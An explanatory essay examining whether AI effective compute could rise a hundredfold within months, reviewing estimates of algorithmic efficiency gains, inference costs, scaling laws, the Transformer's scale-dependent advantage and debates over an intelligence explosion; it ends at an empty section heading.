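# Whether AI Could Become a Hundred Times More Efficient Within Months

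## What a hundredfold gain means and how fast it would have to come

Creating and running a modern AI model takes computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations. AI developers can increase the effective compute behind AI by installing more chips or by finding methods that get more ability out of each operation. A much-debated claim is that both kinds of progress, together with better use of existing chips, could multiply effective compute by a hundred in less than a year. Whether that is plausible depends first on which quantity would grow a hundredfold.

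### Compute, efficiency and their product

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the number of operations used to create a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND for a language model's training compute, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model.

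Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given ability requires. Ho and colleagues count one algorithm as twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same result on a benchmark (a standard test) with half the compute. Researchers can hold constant an image classifier's accuracy, a language model's error in predicting text, or a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The word "algorithmic" is imprecise, and in a newsletter essay Epoch AI prefers "software progress" because better training data also reduces the compute needed and may account for most of the gain.

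Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

E = C × A

Suppose a laboratory trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in a reference year, for which efficiency A is set to 1. A year later it has three times the computing power, and its new methods need only a quarter of the operations for the same result. Physical compute is now 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, efficiency is 4, and effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the old methods, the laboratory would have needed twelve times as many operations as in the reference year to get a model this good. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, has the same structure. It calculates "physical FLOP" from spending and the price-performance of hardware, then adjusts for better algorithms to get "effective FLOP".

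Two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020), did an early version of this multiplication in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they measured a 25-fold gain in efficiency at image recognition over the same years. Multiplying the two gives 7.5 million. They rightly called this part of their work speculative, because the 25 came from one image task, while the largest runs of 2018 mostly trained systems to play games or process language.

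A hundred times the effective compute does not make a model a hundred times as able. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size and data, have roughly this form:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the error, and L₀ is the part that no amount of scaling removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho and colleagues represent better algorithms as steady exponential growth in "effective" N and "effective" D, so a newer model of the same size behaves as if it were larger. Suppose both exponents are 0.3, a value chosen here only for round numbers. A hundredfold gain in effective compute, split into ten times the parameters and ten times the data, then divides each of the two terms by 10^0.3, or about 2, which roughly halves the removable part of the error. The formula can't be used to work out how much that would improve practical ability.

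### What the "100x" could refer to

In the most modest sense, a hundredfold gain means reproducing an existing ability with a hundredth of the training compute. Researchers can measure this catch-up progress fairly directly. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a new model could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, with 44 times less compute.

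Efficiency gains in catching up to existing models can far exceed gains at the frontier. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, a thirty- to fortyfold reduction. But this depended on BERT already existing, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A laboratory whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train can use distillation to make copies of that model with much less compute, but not to produce its successor.

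A much stronger claim is that effective compute at the frontier rises a hundredfold, so that the best model in the world performs as well as one built by the old methods with a hundred times the compute. Evidence about catch-up is a poor guide to this claim and could mislead in either direction. Hernandez and Brown thought their own figure too low as a measure of overall progress, because the largest savings often come before an ability first appears. Scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Nobody ran that experiment, so the data sets don't include the saving.

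The efficiency gain also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but finds that the gain could be only about 20-fold at a small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that is right, there is no single efficiency factor. A technique that saves a lot of compute in a large training run may save little in a small one, so a laboratory that has tested it only on small models does not yet know how much it would save in large ones.

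"100x" can also mean that running a model takes a hundredth of the computation it used to. The same chips can then serve a hundred times as many users or run a hundred times as many copies of an AI system at once, but no single copy becomes more able. Models can also become more able while needing more computation to run. The first reasoning models improved by working through a problem before answering, which made each answer take longer to compute. Hernandez and Brown found that the efficiency of running image-recognition models improved about as fast as training efficiency (18-fold in five years in one comparison), but they had very few data points, and the models they studied look little like today's.

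Measuring efficiency in dollars adds a further complication, because prices also change for reasons unrelated to algorithms. DawnBench, a public contest, asked entrants to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy as cheaply as they could. According to Hernandez and Brown, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold over about four years. Cheaper cloud services, newer chips and fuller use of each chip also helped lower the cost. So a hundredfold gain within months has already happened once, in the dollar cost of one narrow task, but it was not evidence of a hundredfold advance in AI.

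These readings are easy to confuse in practice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an estimate based on training compute, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and an estimate based on prices, which imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months respectively. Prices and counts of training operations are different quantities that could diverge at any time, so these similar figures are not three confirmations of one number.

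The difference also matters for arguments that AI could speed up its own development. Karthik Tadepalli, in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates gains in capability, which let AI systems do a larger share of research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which let them do more work per unit of compute on the tasks they already do. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can substitute for the other. For example, if a system cannot design a good experiment, running more copies of it does not solve that problem.

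### How fast is "within months"?

Let g be the factor by which a quantity grows in a year. After t years it has grown by g^t. Setting this equal to 100 and taking logarithms gives the time to a hundredfold gain:

t = ln 100 / ln g

The number of years needed for a hundredfold gain is ln(100), about 4.6, divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. That is 4.2 years at threefold annual growth, two years at tenfold and one year at hundredfold. A hundredfold gain is about 6.64 doublings, so dividing the available time by 6.64 gives the required doubling time.

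| Hundredfold gain within | One doubling about every | Growth per month | Annual factor g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14 days | 4.6× | 100,000,000 |
| 6 months | 27 days | 2.2× | 10,000 |
| 12 months | 55 days | 1.5× | 100 |
| 24 months | 110 days | 1.2× | 10 |

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a hundredfold gain, or 6.64 doublings, would take 53 months, nearly four and a half years. A faster gain would not require the absurd annual growth rates in the top rows to last a full year. It could come in a single jump, if one discovery could deliver it.

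Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so growth in either one counts toward the hundredfold gain. If a laboratory triples its physical compute in a year, efficiency has to improve only 33-fold, which means doubling about every 72 days instead of every 55. When factors are multiplied, their growth rates add, so two factors that each double every eight months give a product that doubles every four. Growth rates that each look moderate can therefore produce a forecast with a very short timeline, which is why it is worth checking that the factors really are separate.

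### From Good's argument to takeoff speed

The idea that machine progress might suddenly speed up is older than any of these measurements. The mathematician Irving John Good (1965) gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

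Good's date was wrong, but that does not refute his argument. The larger gap is that the argument gives no rate of improvement. His definition implies that the machine can design a better successor, but not that the successor will take less time to develop than the machine did. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the sequence can continue for a long time without becoming an explosion. Much of the later dispute is about this rate. In a book-length debate, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky take opposite sides on whether a self-improving system would quickly pull away from the rest of the world.

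In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating once AI systems can do all the work of AI research. They call that outcome a software intelligence explosion and point out that it could be especially rapid because nobody would have to wait for factories.

"Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and people now disagree sharply about how fast it would be. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, describes a fast takeoff as a surge to superintelligence in a year, months or even days. He doubts this will happen, and estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that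 hit math is coming for AI development*, has shifted toward expecting faster progress. He expects AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and thinks that automated research will then produce a great deal of progress in a single year. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replies that recent gains are concentrated in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress there doesn't necessarily carry over to the other skills self-improvement requires. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but they were only saying it was possible, and the summary doesn't say how fast it would be.

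### The routes to a hundredfold gain

The claim of a hundredfold gain within months combines better algorithms, more hardware and the reuse of chips already installed. Better algorithms raise A in the formula above, and new chips raise C. Reuse can mean two things. Developers might move existing chips to new work. For example, a company that devotes a fifth of its chips to training could raise its training compute at most fivefold by diverting the rest. Or a better algorithm might spread quickly across all the chips already running, so that they do far more than they did the month before. Forecasters call this potential a hardware overhang. It means a software gain could take effect at once, without any construction, but it does not multiply that gain further. An algorithm that is a hundred times as efficient, running on existing chips, gives a factor of 100. Counting the overhang as a separate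 hundredfold gain would wrongly give 10,000.

A feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI would add to these routes. It would raise g over time, so each doubling would take less time than the one before and the simple formula would overstate the wait. The wait would still depend heavily on the initial pace. If the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a hundredfold gain still needs almost 16 months, half of them spent on the first doubling. For the gain to take less than a year, the loop would have to speed up research sharply at the outset or start from a pace much faster than one doubling in eight months.

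## How fast algorithms have been improving

Any forecast of a hundredfold gain depends on how fast algorithms are improving now, which nobody knows precisely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. A hundredfold gain from software alone would take about four years at the slowest of these rates and little more than a year at the fastest. The estimates differ partly because the data are weak and partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to describe different measurements.

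### Reading progress from a curve

A graph can show algorithmic progress, with training compute on the horizontal axis, marked off in factors of ten, and ability on the vertical axis. Models built by the same methods lie on a rising line, since more compute gives more ability. A better method moves the line to the left, because models reach each level of ability with less compute. If this year's methods need a quarter of the compute that last year's did, the line has moved left by a factor of four.

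Researchers estimate how fast algorithms have been improving in two main ways. In the first, which Anson Ho calls "lines on a graph" in his essay for Epoch AI, they pick a level of ability, find the models that successively reached it with less compute, and draw a line through them. This takes few assumptions, but each line usually has only a handful of models on it. In the second, they fit a formula to all the models at once, with ability depending on both compute and release date. This makes fuller use of the data, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

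Researchers estimate algorithmic progress as the growth in ability that training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. The estimates therefore include anything else that raises scores, such as better data and practice on the test itself, and errors in the compute figures distort them too. Most researchers also assume that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every model size, which is doubtful because some methods save more compute in larger models.

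### From AlexNet to GPT-4

Hernandez and Brown measured how the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition fell over time. According to figures OpenAI published with their study, AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train in 2012, and its top five predictions included the right label for 79.1% of test images. GoogLeNet matched that accuracy in 2014 with 4.3 times less compute, ShuffleNet in 2017 with 21 times less, and EfficientNet in 2019 with 44 times less. The compute required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew roughly 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold gain takes almost nine years. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same rate, a halving every 17 months, at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 model.

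"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" also reports much faster gains. In translation from English to French, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) beat a system from three years earlier while using 61 times less compute. AlphaZero matched the Go-playing level of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a year later with an eighth of the compute. The quickest gain came in the video game Dota 2. Three months after OpenAI Five beat the world champions, a retrained version surpassed it with a fifth of the compute.

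A fivefold gain every three months, if it continued, would pass a hundredfold in less than nine months. But the Dota 2 result compares just two training runs, and it may show only how much compute the original run wasted. OpenAI suggests that a new ability often takes a lot of compute at first, and that refined versions then need much less. If so, savings should come quickly just after a breakthrough and more slowly later, so a few months of progress is a poor basis for estimating an annual rate.

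The main weakness of the AlexNet figure is that it depends on the chosen test and pass mark. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that if the mark is low, an old method can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms appear to matter little. If the mark is high, the old method might need an enormous amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the gain. Hernandez and Brown also counted only the final training run, although some of the later models came from automated searches over many designs, which can take a lot of compute themselves.

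In their 2024 paper on language models, Ho and colleagues fitted the scaling law given earlier, with effective parameters and effective data that grow even when the real N and D stay fixed:

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the current year, Y₀ is the reference year, and g_N and g_D are the fitted growth rates. Since training compute is about 6ND, the compute needed to reach a fixed error falls by a factor of exp(g_N + g_D) each year. The central estimate of that factor for 2012 to 2023 was about three, so the two rates add up to roughly 1.1. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes for simplicity that the two rates are equal, so each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying both the parameters and the data by 1.7.

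The estimate is very uncertain. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, calculated with updated data. He also concedes that the formula wrongly assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The paper covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

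Other researchers still use the threefold figure most often. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* takes it from Epoch AI's online dashboard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as a conservative value while citing a newer estimate of sixfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study. None of these figures is a new measurement, so their agreement adds little evidence.

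### Sixfold or sixtyfold

Old benchmarks are hard to use for more recent estimates because models soon score close to 100% on them, after which the scores no longer separate good models from better ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, so researchers can compare models that have never taken the same test. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

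They then related ability to training compute:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the ability gained from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k they needed models that differed in compute but shared a recipe. Only three families qualified, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every model. Among the most able models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the equivalent growth in the logarithm of compute:

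exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year. Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from k, which measures how much ability extra compute adds. If k is small, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The first two Llama generations imply yearly rates of fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, for reasons Ho, Denain and colleagues could not identify. Across model families, the yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50.

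Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. When the researchers estimated k from every model with a known training compute, the rate fell to 2.7-fold, though they expected this method to give too low a figure. A simple regression on compute and date gave twentyfold, but it has trouble separating the effects of compute and algorithms because both improved over the same years. Estimates from lines on a graph ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

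*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen. Aaron Scher wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, five points apart, he fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the threshold with less compute than any before them. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights he set by judgment, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

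The slopes behind these two numbers vary widely. The compute requirement fell 8.6-fold a year at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25, and almost 30,000-fold at 45. The line for 45 covers only seven months. It begins with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with far less. Scher points out that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Leaving out the row for 45 and keeping his other weights lowers the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median stays near 16, so it is the safer of his two results.

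Scher answered some of the criticism by rerunning the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which both used very high training compute. The average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. A tenfold reduction in that time is about fortyfold a year. After weighing the other literature, he estimates overall catch-up progress at twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One critic in the comments thought the method exaggerated progress, but agreed that threefold was too low and expected the same measure to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

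### What the 2026 studies add

A larger data set shows more directly how catch-up and frontier progress can differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tried to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, its release period and its developer. Scores enter as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, and release in the last of three periods rather than the first adds 0.692. The later date is therefore worth

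10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

times the compute. The middles of the two periods lie about 19 months apart, so this works out at roughly three and a half times a year. It represents the progress that all developers shared, after allowing for the advantages of particular companies. Even so, the annual rate is shaky. The regression puts the entire gain between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, which is hard to believe as a description of steady research.

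In the same data, progress was faster in matching earlier results with less compute. The least compute a major developer used to reach a modest score (15% after correction for guessing) fell fiftyfold over about two years. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell close to 8,000-fold. At the frontier, they compared Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The extra compute was enough to account for the whole improvement without better algorithms.

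That appears to contradict the Rosetta Stone result. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year, and that about 0.3 of those units would have come without any increase in training compute. Software would then account for around half of frontier progress, while Mertens and colleagues attribute a modest share to it. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. In the Rosetta Stone data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so Mertens and colleagues miss what may have been the largest software improvement of the period. They also relied on one website's compute estimates for several large proprietary models, though their main findings held when they removed those models.

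In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They derived this ceiling from earlier models and checked whether later ones stayed within it, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, the old ceiling still fit the new models with errors below 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the ceiling kept rising. If efficiency had grown sixteenfold a year on all tasks, the old ceilings should have failed on most of the benchmarks. A gain concentrated in mathematics fits better with improvements in post-training, where developers have worked hard on problems with checkable answers.

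### Why the estimates disagree

The high figures mostly describe catch-up, where developers already know that an ability is possible and what to aim for, while the lower figures come from attempts to measure progress at the frontier.

Distillation adds to catch-up progress, and researchers disagree over whether to count it. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, because the compute for the final training run doesn't include the compute used for the larger teacher model. Scher counts them, because developers who want to catch up will use whatever models exist. When Ho, Denain and colleagues included distilled models, their rate fell only from sixfold to fivefold. But many companies don't disclose whether they distilled a model or how much machine-written training text they used, so the supposedly undistilled group may also contain distilled models.

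It is harder to decide whether gains from better data count as algorithmic progress. Filtering out poor web pages, or adding worked solutions to mathematics problems, can reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance without any new algorithm. A laboratory that wants a better model benefits just as much. But some of the new data resemble the tests. Scher's critics pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that recent indices give weight to tasks such as using software tools, for which hardly anyone trained models two years earlier. This makes old models look worse than they were and exaggerates the gain in efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect and found that models scored higher on benchmarks that leading developers publicise than on others, but only by about a fifth of a year's progress, which could have been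 chance.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress capture post-training badly, so they are probably too low. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the same of software that lets a model use tools. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on mathematics and science questions. It also lists an informal figure of threefold a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Laboratories publish so little about the compute they use in post-training that nobody can fit a reliable trend.

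The selection of models also affects the estimates. Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after allowing for developer and release date. Trend lines keep only the most efficient model so far, so as companies release more models, the lowest compute on record will tend to fall by chance, even if the typical model gets no better. Errors in the compute figures have the same effect, because an underestimate makes a model look more efficient than it is. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year until he found that the compute estimates for two models were wrong. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate for it, so his line probably starts too high.

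Anson Ho offers one comparison that avoids much of this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Comparing that gain with how much earlier GPT models improved with more compute suggests that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That seems reasonable as a rate for catch-up. For the frontier, there is little evidence for a rate above sixfold, but the studies that find about threefold leave out much of what reasoning models contributed.

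### The cost of running a model

Prices are another way to measure progress, since developers publish them while keeping training compute secret. By most estimates, they have fallen faster than the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher calculated how quickly the price of a million tokens fell at each level of ability and got a median of 37-fold a year and a weighted average of 82-fold. He also cites an Epoch AI analysis with rates of 9-, 40- and 900-fold a year at three levels of ability, and an OpenAI estimate of 40-fold.

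The price per token can fall while the cost of finishing a task falls much less or even rises. The newer of the two Qwen models needed a tenth of the older one's training compute and cost about the same per token, but it was more expensive to run because it used many more tokens to reason through its answers. Part of the reduction in training compute measured by Scher's method had therefore shifted to inference.

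Researchers at MIT corrected for this in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by tracking the cost of completing a whole benchmark. Scher reports that they found the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that decline still came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To remove these effects, they looked only at open models, which anyone can download and offer as a service, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

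GovAI's Karthik Tadepalli uses the same group's work on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The inference compute needed for a fixed score fell about 3.2-fold a year. Because this figure comes from a small number of open models over a short period, he combines it with three estimates from training and arrives at 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Inference efficiency may therefore have improved about as fast as the more cautious estimates for training efficiency. Scher accepts that this is some evidence against the highest training figures, but it isn't decisive, because a developer can use more of one kind of compute to reduce the need for the other.

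### How long software alone would take

The table below shows how long a hundredfold gain would take at each of the main estimated rates, if hardware stays fixed and the pace doesn't change. Assuming a constant pace is optimistic, since laboratories achieved these rates while rapidly adding staff and computing power. The result for threefold growth differs slightly from the 53 months implied by an eight-month halving time because both rates are rounded.

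None of the central estimates reaches a hundredfold within a year. The fastest comes close, but it measures how soon others could reproduce an existing ability with a hundredth of the compute, and it depends heavily on one threshold. The best supported of the higher rates for the frontier is sixfold a year. At that rate, more hardware or faster research would have to supply a further factor of about 17 to reach a hundredfold in twelve months. Software alone would deliver the gain in less than a year only near the top of Scher's interval, where a rate of 200-fold a year would take about ten months.

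| Efficiency gain per year | Source and what it measures | Doubling time | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | OpenAI, training for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 106 months |
| 2.5× | GovAI, pooled estimate for running and training models | 9 months | 60 months |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 7.6 months | 50 months |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues, training of the most able models | 4.6 months | 31 months |
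| 10× | Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 3.6 months | 24 months |
| 16× | MIRI, catch-up, median | 3 months | 20 months |
| 60× | MIRI, catch-up, weighted average | 2 months | 13.5 months |

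## Where the gains came from and whether one discovery could bring them at once

An annual rate doesn't show whether progress came in many small steps or a few large ones. Sixfold growth a year could come from laboratories adding dozens of modest improvements, in which case a sudden hundredfold gain would need a great many of them at once. But if one or two discoveries produced most of the growth, another of that size might be enough.

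### Swapping the parts of a modern model

To find the sources of past gains, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced its parts one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. Most parts made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of representing word order and 1.87 for moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, made a difference of less than 5%.

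Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later papers that compare it with other methods, and larger gains than the team measured in its own tests.

The savings also overlapped. When the researchers reversed four of the changes together, they expected the modern version to be about 3.4 times as efficient as this "retro" Transformer, the product of the separate gains. It was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine runs worse there than it did in the Model T, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates what each new part contributes. Forecasts that multiply the gains from a list of promising techniques may therefore be too high. Ten improvements of 1.6-fold each multiply to a factor of 110, but could yield far less in a real model.

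### A method whose advantage grows with scale

Unlike these refinements, the Transformer saved a larger share of compute as scale increased. Before it, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A Transformer uses attention, which relates each token directly to the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, with Transformers from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same error at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

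The curves they fitted to these results have the form

L − L₀ = A × C^(−α)

This is the earlier scaling law with training compute C in place of model size and data, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given Transformer:

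C_LSTM / C_Transformer ∝ C_Transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_Transformer^0.39

Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. On these curves, that advantage grows from sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to roughly ninetyfold at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Researchers call such a method scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method discovered today that makes training three times more efficient at first but might make a much larger training run a hundred times more efficient years later. Most of the gain from a discovery can thus come years after it, and measured efficiency keeps rising in the meantime even if nobody invents anything else.

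A correction to how developers divided their compute between parameters and data had a similar effect. An influential 2020 analysis by Jared Kaplan and colleagues implied that, with ten times the compute, developers should use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the study behind the Chinchilla model found that the two should grow about equally, by a little over threefold each. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by about 3.4 at 10²² and 7 at 10²³. The mistake wasted little compute at the scales Kaplan's group had tested, which helps explain why it lasted two years.

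Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the compute of leading models in 2023 and divided the total gain among the changes that produced it. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for about 352-fold, rebalancing model size and data for 3.7-fold, and all the changes that don't depend on scale for 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, almost nine-tenths of the progress came from the Transformer and the rebalancing.

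Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period, so a factor of six or seven remains unexplained. The paper's abstract gives a higher total of 6,930-fold, which leaves a factor of about three. Better data could explain the rest, as could small improvements the experiments left out.

The 352-fold figure is the least secure of the three. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to extend their lines across more than five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. A better-tuned LSTM could also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have hardly tried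 to do the same for LSTMs.

### Progress that depends on more compute

If the growing advantage is real, the annual rates in the previous section partly measure how fast developers were buying chips. Forethought estimates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that smaller gain would have come from a single change, the switch to Transformers. With compute held fixed, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

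This complicates the formula for effective compute, E = C × A, because part of the growth in A came from growth in C. Multiplying past software progress by future hardware growth can still give a reasonable forecast if hardware keeps growing at its old pace. But if chips stay fixed and better algorithms have to supply the whole gain, the past software trend overstates how fast progress would be.

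Whether efficiency appears to improve at all can depend on the model used for comparison. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate saves about half the training compute at any scale. If a company trained such a model every year with more compute and changed nothing else, its efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

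The twofold estimate may be too low. Forethought cites two later studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One puts it at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other at twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but if either is right, methods already in use will save more compute as training runs grow. Other techniques may become less useful as compute grows. Forethought also cites evidence that filtering out poor training text helps small models but becomes useless or harmful with enough compute.

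### Which advances need large experiments

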